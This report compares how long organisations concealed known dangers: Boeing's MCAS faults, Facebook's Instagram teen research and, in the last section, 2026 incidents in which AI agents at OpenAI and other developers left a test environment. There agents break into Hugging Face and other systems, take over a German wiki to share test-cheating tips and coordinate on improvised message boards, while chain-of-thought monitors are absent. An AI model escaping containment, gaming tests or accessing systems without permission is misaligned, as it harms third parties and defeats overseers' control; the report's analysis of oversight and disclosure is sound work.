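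Boeing noticed the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered passenger service. It put off correcting the software until 2020, when it planned to launch a later model. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

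The FAA did not consider the alert essential to safety, but it had certified a design that included the alert, so every MAX had to have a working one. Boeing's legal position was therefore much weaker on the alert than on the simulator test.

The table gives the concealment interval for each of three matters.

| What Boeing knew | Boeing's discovery or decision | Notification | Disclosure | Concealment interval |
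|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react | November 2012 | None found | October 2019, at a House hearing | Almost seven years |
| MCAS had become more powerful | March 2016 | Disputed: Boeing says it told the FAA several times | By June 2019, in the press | Up to 38 months |
| Most sensor-disagreement alerts did not work | August 2017 | After the first crash | By May 2019, when Boeing issued a statement | Up to 21 months |

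### The flight of 28 October 2018

The Lion Air aircraft that crashed on 29 October 2018 had nearly crashed the day before. A mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a used one that a Florida company had rebuilt, and the replacement gave false readings. On the 90-minute flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up.

A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat on the flight deck, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They did so, adjusted the stabiliser by hand for most of the flight, and landed safely. This was a near miss, because the crew recovered with the help of a pilot who was there by chance.

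In the maintenance log, the captain recorded warnings about airspeed, altitude and a pressure difference. He left out the stall warning that shook the control column, the uncommanded movement of the stabiliser and, most importantly, the use of the switches. The next crew therefore did not know how the previous one had regained control. On their flight from Jakarta, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

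The captain's entry was poor, but nothing suggests that he meant to hide anything. He could not have named MCAS, because the manual did not mention it. He also had no working alert to tell him that the sensors disagreed, and a pilot who trusted the manual would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that they agreed. A working alert might have led the crew or the mechanics to the new sensor, but they might still not have replaced it before the next departure.

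Lion Air's maintenance was also at fault. The mechanic gave investigators photographs that supposedly documented his repair, but they showed a different aircraft. A year later the FAA revoked the Florida company's repair certificate, partly because of poor record-keeping.

Aviation has confidential schemes for reporting near misses, but the two flights were less than a day apart, so the maintenance log was probably the only record that could have reached the second crew in time.

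### Between the crashes

Boeing suspected MCAS within days of the Lion Air crash. On 6 November 2018 it sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings and unexpected movement of the stabiliser, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on the same subject the next day. Neither document named MCAS, although the FAA had mentioned it in a draft before deleting the reference. After airlines asked questions, Boeing described MCAS in a message to them on 10 November. By then, pilots had been flying the MAX with passengers for about 18 months.

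This partial disclosure did not lead to the MAX being grounded, in part because it came with what looked like an adequate remedy. The directive required pilots to follow the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, which ends with using the cutout switches. If crews could recognise the fault within a few seconds, the procedure would protect them until Boeing had corrected the software. The best evidence that they might not was the ten-second test, in which one of Boeing's own pilots had failed to respond to MCAS in time. Airlines now knew how MCAS worked, but Boeing had not told them about the test. Officials had likewise admitted the Goldsboro accident while withholding the evidence of how dangerous it had been.

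The crew on 28 October had needed a third pilot to tell them to use the switches, and airliners do not normally carry one. But the recovery could also have seemed reassuring, because the switches had worked.

In December 2018 FAA staff calculated that, without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. If the aircraft stayed in service for 30 to 45 years, this would mean a crash every two or three years on average. But Boeing had yet to build most of the fleet, and a correction was on its way, so the risk over the next few months would have looked much smaller. According to Aviation Week, Boeing and the FAA concluded that the software needed changing but that the danger to aircraft already flying did not justify anything beyond the directive.

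The next crash came three months after the estimate. This suggests that the estimate was too low, although a single crash cannot prove it. FAA officials repeatedly said that they lacked the data to justify a grounding, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 15 crashes. The estimate may not have reached the people who most needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff a year later that he was not familiar with its details.

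The FAA had reasons for concern before the second crash, so hidden information does not fully explain the delay. In a December 2018 briefing, Boeing admitted that it had not repeated its failure analysis after expanding MCAS, and that it had never tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could trigger it. The FAA found no breach of its rules. In January 2019 one of its offices began to review the certification of MCAS, and a February draft of the review suggested that the assumptions about pilots' reactions were faulty. Managers were still reading the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

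Lion Air's reputation may have made the aircraft seem less suspect. The European Union had banned the airline from 2007 to 2016. The captain of the crashed flight had more than 5,100 hours on the 737 and his first officer more than 4,200, but some people blamed the crash on inexperienced pilots.

Boeing was still trying to limit pilot training on MCAS. On 30 January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual remained valid, and proposed that pilots need only read about the system. The FAA warned on 1 March that reading alone might not be enough.

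On 10 March a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The crew used the cutout switches, as the directive required, but the force of the air on the stabiliser made the wheel very hard to turn by hand. They switched the power back on to try to raise the nose, and MCAS pushed it down again. All 157 people on board died.

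China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX. The FAA followed on 13 March, after identifying similarities between the two crashes. In November, the agency defended its conduct in reply to the House report, saying it had acted immediately on all the information available.

### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots must train in a simulator before they fly the aircraft. Boeing has made the disagreement alert work and put MCAS in the manual. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the company understood after the accidents that pilots wanted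 more information.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information even where the agency has delegated the certification work. This includes:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew;
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
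- any handling flaw that breaks the rules unless software corrects it.

Manufacturers must also report later changes to such systems, and the pilots' manuals must describe any system that can act without a command. Other provisions limit what the FAA may delegate, give it a say in who acts on its behalf, and protect whistleblowers at manufacturers.

The first and third duties would clearly have covered MCAS. The second is less certain to have revealed the 2012 test, because it depends on the manufacturer's judgement, and Boeing had convinced itself that pilots would react in time. A company could repeat the mistake in good faith, although the FAA would now have more of the information it needs to notice it.

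The case strongly supports (a), the claim that nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret. Before the first crash, Boeing made MCAS more dangerous and postponed repairing the alert. Between the crashes it worked on new software, but none of it reached an aircraft in service. The simulator test is only technically an exception. Boeing was already redesigning MCAS when the public first heard of the test in October 2019, seven months after the grounding, but it was doing so because two aircraft had crashed.

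The grounding is evidence against (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, and the aircraft kept flying. The second crash, four months later, led to its grounding within three days, before anyone had published the test or the internal emails. The 2020 law fits (b) better. Congress probably acted because of the 346 deaths, and might well have tightened certification without the disclosures. But the documents explain much of the law's content, because its duties to disclose closely match what investigators found in Boeing's files.

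### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but immediately agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and met certain conditions for three years. The victims' families objected that nobody had consulted them. Their lawyer writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that they proved in court that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. Judge Reed O'Connor, who heard the case in Texas, accepted that the dead were victims of Boeing's crime and called it possibly the deadliest corporate crime in American history. In 2022, however, a jury acquitted Boeing's chief technical pilot of fraud.

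On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, under President Trump, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and asked the judge to dismiss the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing.

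The new deal required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025 because he believed the law left him no choice, though he thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to protect passengers.

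An appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026. At a hearing the month before, Boeing's lawyer had said that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes and had taken extraordinary steps to improve its internal processes. He also said that more than 60 families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Other families asked the full court to review the ruling, but it refused in May 2026, saying it had no jurisdiction, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Civil claims continue, and in August a jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the second crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

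The money for compliance and safety could pay for some reforms. Whether Boeing has changed enough is still in dispute. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine it $3.1 million for safety violations, including interfering with safety officials' independence. If the FAA is right, a problem that the 2020 law was supposed to correct continued for several years after the law passed.

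## Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers, 2019–2026

Between 2019 and 2021, Facebook's researchers asked teenagers how Instagram, the company's photo-sharing app, affected them, and some of the answers were alarming. Facebook, renamed Meta in October 2021, kept the studies private until an employee copied them and gave them to a newspaper. Outsiders did not see Boeing's ten-second simulator test either, but two crashes later showed that the danger was real. In Facebook's case there was no accident to settle what the studies meant, and the company and its critics still disagree about them.

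### The studies

In 2019 Facebook's researchers studied teenagers in the United States and Britain. They held focus groups with 40 Instagram users who were struggling with body image, self-esteem or low mood, and they surveyed 2,605 teenagers, about half in each country. Teenagers in the focus groups blamed Instagram, without prompting, for rising anxiety and depression, which became one of the most quoted findings. The survey results were less negative, with about eight in ten American respondents saying that Instagram made them feel better about themselves or made no difference.

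A separate survey covered people aged 13 and over in six countries. The researchers presented it internally in November 2019, with a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". A March 2020 presentation gave the figure as 32 per cent, which is so close to the earlier result that it probably came from the same survey. Another internal report from 2020 found that 40 per cent of teenage boys experienced "negative social comparison", meaning that they felt worse after comparing themselves with others.

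The largest study asked about 50,000 people in ten countries how they compared their appearance with other people's on Instagram. Nearly half of teenage girls said they did so often or always, and about a third felt extreme pressure to look perfect. Like the earlier research, the study relied on what users said about themselves.

### What "one in three" measured

The one-in-three figure covers only teenage girls who had reported the problem in question, according to notes that Facebook later added to the slides. The survey listed 22 "hard life moments", such as loneliness, family stress and sleep problems, and asked each person whether they had experienced six of them, chosen at random, in the past 30 days. These questions did not mention Instagram. Anyone who answered yes was then asked more about one of the problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no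 impact.

The percentages therefore cover only teenage girls who had recently had trouble with body image and whom the survey then asked about it. Of these, 22 per cent said Instagram had made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said it had no impact, which leaves 32.5 per cent who said it had made them feel worse. If half of all teenage girls had such trouble in a given month, those who felt worse would make up about one in six of all teenage girls.

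Fewer than 150 girls across the six countries answered the questions about body image, so fewer than 50 can have said that Instagram made things worse. Even with a random sample of 150, the usual margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way, giving a range from 25 to 40 per cent. This sample was not random, and the researchers did not adjust for people who had declined to answer.

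A bigger sample would not have shown that Instagram caused the harm. A girl asked whether the app made her feel worse has to guess how she would have felt without it. She may blame Instagram because she has heard that it is harmful, or overlook an effect that built up slowly. Girls who already feel bad about their bodies may also seek out pictures that upset them, in which case their feelings partly determine what they see on the app. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare similar people who used the app differently, ideally in an experiment that assigned how they used it.

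Still, the answers gave Facebook reason to be concerned and to investigate whether Instagram was making users feel worse. Facebook was better placed than anyone outside the company to run the experiment.

### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook answered the newspaper reports on 26 September 2021 in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), by its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury. She objected that the *Wall Street Journal* had not made clear which teenagers the percentages were based on. She pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems shown on the slide, all except body image, more of the teenage girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51 per cent said it had helped and 13 per cent said it had made things worse.

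Raychoudhury made a similar point about suicidal thoughts. The *Journal* had reported that, among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13 per cent in Britain and 6 per cent in America traced them to Instagram. She replied that this was about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed, or roughly 26 teenagers. The correction is fair, but if the survey was at all representative, the same share of Instagram's tens of millions of teenage users would be several hundred thousand people.

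On 29 September the company gave two sets of slides to Congress and published them with notes on almost every slide. In the notes, it called the causal language in the researchers' headlines "myopic" and said one subtitle might be sensational. It also said that staff usually presented such slides live, to colleagues who knew the limits of the research.

Facebook's objections about the denominator and causation were right, but they also apply to the evidence it offered in its own defence. The finding that Instagram helped with 11 of 12 problems came from the same unrepresentative survey and also relied on teenagers' guesses about cause and effect. Raychoudhury nevertheless wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens". She also said teenagers were roughly three times more likely to say Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse, but the American numbers she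 gave, 346 and 137, give a ratio of about 2.5.

Critics answered that the researchers had thought the results serious enough to warn their colleagues in blunt words, and that Facebook disowned those words only after the public had read them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal called the research a bombshell, which Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, denied. Academics argued that if the studies were too weak to support the newspaper's conclusions, Facebook could have let outsiders examine the data and run better studies. In December 2021 a large group of researchers asked in an open letter that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, allow this.

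### What the company said while it held the studies

In March 2021, Zuckerberg told a House hearing that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people could have mental health benefits. Some of his company's own results supported this, but he left out the others. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably quite small.

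The clearest act of concealment came in August 2021, when Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to ask Facebook what its research had found about young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that included none of its studies, and said it kept internal research confidential so that staff could speak frankly. Raychoudhury later denied that the company had been hiding anything, saying it had publicly discussed the good and bad effects of social media for more than a decade. That was true, but the senators had asked for the company's own results. No law required Facebook to publish them, just as none had required Boeing to share its simulator test.

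By then Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the team that dealt with political misinformation, had copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network. She left the company in May 2021. A large part of the workforce could read much of what she copied, because Facebook let staff read one another's research. She gave the documents to the *Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. The SEC has a programme that protects whistleblowers, as some AI laws now do.

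The *Journal* published its article on Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021. Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. She said the company had repeatedly put profit before safety, and asked Congress to require it to open its research to outsiders.

The concealment interval is therefore about 22 months for the one-in-three finding (November 2019 to September 2021) and about 18 months for the March 2020 presentation, with no detection lag.

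### Changes before and after the leak

Facebook made some changes while the studies were private. According to Facebook's notes, the November 2019 research helped staff develop well-being guides in Instagram's search section. In May 2021 Instagram let users hide the number of likes on posts, a feature connected with social comparison. The *Journal* reported that the company's tests had found no improvement in well-being from hiding like counts.

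Instagram reversed one of its changes. In October 2019 it removed filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, but in April 2020 Zuckerberg refused to make the ban permanent and said he had seen no data showing that the filters did harm, according to a complaint later filed by state attorneys general. Claim (a), that nobody reformed anything while the matter was secret, is therefore not strictly true of Instagram, but the changes were small and mostly optional.

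Soon after the leak, on 27 September 2021, Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13. The publicity almost certainly affected the timing, but 44 attorneys general had already asked the company in May to drop the plan. The slides were published and hearings were held within days of the pause, but neither was a reform, and larger changes took years.

| What happened | Date | Time since the *Journal*'s report |
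|---|---|---|
| Instagram paused its app for children | September 2021 | 13 days |
| Instagram offered "Take a Break" reminders | December 2021 | Under three months |
| 42 attorneys general sued Meta | October 2023 | 25 months |
| Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings | September 2024 | Three years |
| A court ordered limits on teenagers' use | August 2026 | Almost five years |
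| Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act | Not by August 2026 | None after almost five years |

The reminders to take a break had little effect, because few people used them. Mosseri had promoted the feature in public, but at a trial in 2026 lawyers for the states confronted him with an internal document putting use among teenagers at 1.8 per cent, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

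In February 2022, Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a legal duty of care towards children. The Senate passed it in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not, and a new version was still pending in the Senate at the end of August 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement*.

Foreign governments acted sooner, but most had started before the leak. Britain published a draft of its Online Safety Act in May 2021, four months before the *Journal*'s report, and the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020. Haugen testified to legislators in both places and may have strengthened the bills. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms. Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* influenced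 the campaign for that law at least as much as the 2019 documents did.

### The states' lawsuit and other trials

The lawsuits have the clearest link to the leak. The states began a joint investigation in November 2021. It followed the newspaper reports about what the company knew, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued, alleging that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children and had assured the public that the apps were safe. The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023) reports that they also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of a federal privacy law.

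The suits exposed more research, because American courts can make a company hand over its files. One study unsealed in November 2025, known inside the company as Project Mercury, had a better design than the surveys Haugen copied. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. According to the court filings, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project and said internally that media coverage of the company had influenced the answers. It has since said the method was flawed.

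Meta's objection has some merit, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The study also concerned Facebook rather than Instagram, and was not specifically about teenagers. But it compared people's feelings with and without the app, which the surveys could not do. Meta dismissed its surveys as unable to show causation, but it stopped research that came closer to showing it.

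Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to Facebook as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, testified about other studies. According to the National Law Review, he said that young users had harmful experiences much more often than the company disclosed. Part of the gap may exist because Meta's regular public reports estimated how often people saw posts that broke its rules, whereas a survey can also count unwelcome messages and posts that the rules allow.

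Several cases reached juries or settled in 2026:

- In Los Angeles, a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and so harmed a young woman who became addicted to them as a child. It awarded $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million. On 9 June the judge refused a new trial, and both companies said they would appeal, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*.
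- In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled users about children's safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million, as Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports. The state's judgments in the matter later rose to more than $900 million. Meta is contesting them.
- In Kentucky, a school district wanted social media companies to pay for what it had spent on pupils' mental health. Meta settled on 21 May, shortly before the trial, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). The next such trial, brought by schools in Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027.

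Thousands of other suits are waiting, about 3,300 in California's state courts and 2,400 in federal court as of June 2026.

In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a separate and much larger penalty, $25 billion, in a case unrelated to teenagers' mental health. The case was about statements on privacy, misinformation and hate speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). New Mexico had sued in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested millions of users' data. The judge found that Facebook had promised to tell users when an app misused their data and had deliberately not done so. Meta plans to appeal.

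### The settlement of August 2026

In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the states' claims against Meta, finding that disputed facts about deception and harmful design had to be resolved at trial. The federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. Gonzalez Rogers approved that agreement the same day. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

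Ortutay and Chan compared the sum with Meta's revenue of $201 billion in 2025. About 30 per cent of the money will reach the states only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching amount. But legal costs of about $10 billion connected with the agreement contributed to a 37 per cent fall in Meta's third-quarter operating income from a year earlier.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the changes to the apps. For users under 18, Meta must:

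- limit use to two hours a day and block it from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction;
- silence notifications at night and during school hours;
- hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- offer a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

Meta must also check users' ages more thoroughly and allow in an independent auditor. It has six months from 27 August to change the apps, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so some reforms may not arrive until early 2027.

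The settlement is fairly good evidence for (b), the claim that disclosure causes reform. The investigation began two months after the *Journal*'s report, and the rules on likes and filters address the social comparison that Facebook's researchers had described. But the states also needed a lawsuit, years of access to company files and the threat of a very large penalty. Thousands of private suits and new state laws had an influence too. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that most of the requirements resemble duties in those state laws, and that many overlap with what Meta says its Teen Accounts already do.

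It is also too early to say whether the changes will help teenagers. A two-hour limit responds to the complaint about addictive design, but the leaked surveys did not show that two hours is safe or that three is harmful.

### Whether the leak discouraged research

On the day Haugen testified, Zuckerberg warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to look. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument does not depend on his motives. Texas A&M's blood tests had raised the same problem. Facebook's rivals had published no comparable research on teenagers, and nobody was reporting on any research of theirs in September 2021.

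Meta became more guarded, and in October 2021 it restricted access to some internal discussion groups on safety that had been open to much of the company. Four years later, current and former employees gave Congress documents about research on children in virtual reality. They said that after Haugen's disclosure, company lawyers had begun to screen sensitive studies and had sometimes blocked them. They also said the company had advised researchers to describe their findings more vaguely or to involve lawyers so that the work would be legally confidential. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

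In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found evidence of the same practice in Meta's research on teenagers. The judge concluded that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings that might expose the company to lawsuits, and refused to let Meta keep those exchanges confidential. Meta replied that the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

Meta kept studying the subject. During the 2023–24 school year, its researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and then looked at what Instagram had shown them. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, posts related to eating disorders or body judgement made up 10.5 per cent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for the other teenagers. The researchers noted that this did not prove that the posts caused the feelings, since unhappy teenagers might have sought out such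 posts. Unlike the 2019 surveys, the study checked what teenagers had seen as well as how they felt. It stayed internal until reporters obtained it in 2025.

Project Mercury also complicates Zuckerberg's argument, because Meta stopped it in 2020, before any leak. Fear of bad publicity seems to have discouraged some research even then. Nobody outside the company knows how many studies it ran each year, so the claim that the total fell after 2021 is unproven. There is better evidence that fewer employees could read the research and that lawyers had more control over it. These restrictions make another leak like Haugen's less likely, since she could copy so much only because so many people had access.

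The settlement deals with this only in part. It provides for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American, and the auditor will publish summaries of its findings. However, Tech Policy Press (2026) reports a widespread fear that the public will learn little from it. The auditor may see only documents that are not legally privileged, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), so it could not see any study that Meta can properly classify as legal advice. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that when Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal at a hearing, she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege.

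## Unauthorised actions by AI agents at OpenAI and other developers, 2026

During 2026, AI agents at several companies entered websites and computer systems without permission. The companies seem to have kept the incidents they knew about secret for days, weeks or a few months, whereas Facebook had held its research on teenagers for almost two years when an employee leaked it. These intervals look short partly because the events are recent, since an incident from 2026 that stays hidden for ten years cannot be on the record yet. In many cases OpenAI also did not know what its agents had done until someone looked, so it had nothing to conceal before then.

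### What the agents were doing

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see what the models could do, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on a closed environment to contain the agents. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers on OpenAI's own network and then on other companies' systems, and pooled their findings on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores, because the agents had misunderstood how OpenAI marked the test.

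California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November 2026. The state says about 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team then spent two weeks on repairs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

The attack was therefore a real but fairly small accident for Hugging Face, and closer to a near miss for everyone else. In its lawsuit, California warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The agents had the skills for such attacks, but they were looking for test answers and were unlikely to find them at a power company.

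### Who found out, and when

The table covers seven cases. For several of them, only the month of discovery is known, so the detection lag and the concealment interval are ranges.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Detection lag | Concealment interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with early signs in May | 20 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | Nine days | One day |
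| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure, according to employees | 4 September, by Reuters | Unclear | Weeks |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Later in September, after OpenAI told the government on 10 September | One to three months | Up to two months |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October, by OpenAI | Two to three months | Two to six weeks |
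| OpenAI: hospital data | June | August or September, or possibly earlier | Mid-October, by OpenAI | Unclear | Two weeks to four months |
| Google | May | Unclear | By a press report, which Google confirmed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic | Unclear | Under four months |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had its first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, according to Infobae's summary of the lawsuit, a monitoring tool warned that agents were searching for vulnerabilities. OpenAI assumed that this was part of a test and carried on. The mistake is understandable because some of the tests involved finding vulnerabilities, but that also made it easy for staff to explain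 an alarm away.

By 4 July the agents had overloaded the internal server that held their board. When the security team repaired the server, it wiped the board without realising it, because the team's leaders had not heard what their colleagues saw in May, or had not understood why it was important. The repair also closed one route to wider access, but by 8 July agents had built a new board and regained access to the internet. Their attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

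OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Its investigators linked the activity to the break-in the next day, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face and the public.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different account. It says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's version is more detailed, and it fits better with the report Hugging Face made to the police before it knew who was responsible. The two accounts may be closer than they seem if OpenAI's investigators learned what to look for from the public announcement of 16 July. In either case, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI's alarm went off only after the attack was over.

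OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover its part in the breach and then concealed it for one day. It published the separate observations from May on 26 August, about three months after the team made them, and it is unclear how much the team understood at the time.

OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the attack. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a *chain of thought*, and another AI model can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was using such monitors on many of its training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It has since estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from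 the incident.

California alleges another kind of concealment, which began before the attack. It says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to KPBS, the company has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If its leaders knew this when they gave the assurances, they were hiding a known weakness, as Boeing did when it did not disclose the ten-second simulator test. No court has yet tested the allegation.

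### The German wiki

Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German website, for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in their tests. Reuters revealed this on 4 September, nine days after OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026).

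Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI then denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. As Nolan reports it, the denial covered only lawyers, not executives, so both statements could be true. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

In November California also accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The accusation may not be independent evidence, because the state drew partly on published reports and may be relying on the same employees. It is plausible but unproven that OpenAI pressured employees. The company's silence about the wiki is better established, because Reuters had strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew about it, and the company has not denied knowing.

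In its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", and so had described such behaviour in research publications, including the *system cards* that developers publish about new models. It said it had reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

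This has some merit, because OpenAI's post of 26 August describes agents that left notes in an outside system, which other agents then found and used to work together. The post illustrates this with an invented web address. A careful reader could have learned that agents behaved this way, but not that they had taken over a real website belonging to someone else.

But a research publication does little for the owner of a site that agents are using. OpenAI also had a better precedent by then. In July it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and announced its role within a day. In early September it was still notifying other parties affected by its models in what it called less significant ways, so it knew that outsiders had an interest in hearing about smaller cases too.

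After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI directly whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Facebook was similarly unforthcoming with two senators in 2021.

The European Commission may have known about the wiki before the public did. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, which European law requires for serious cases, but it would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had notified a regulator while keeping the matter from the public and Congress. If it arrived later, the news story may have prompted OpenAI to send it.

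### Failure to look and failure to tell

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment and six reports on behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

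Incidents that OpenAI found late look the same on a list of this kind as those it announced late, but they are different failures. The date OpenAI learned of each incident helps separate them. All four incidents that it added in mid-October happened in June, and it was unaware of three of them until August or September.

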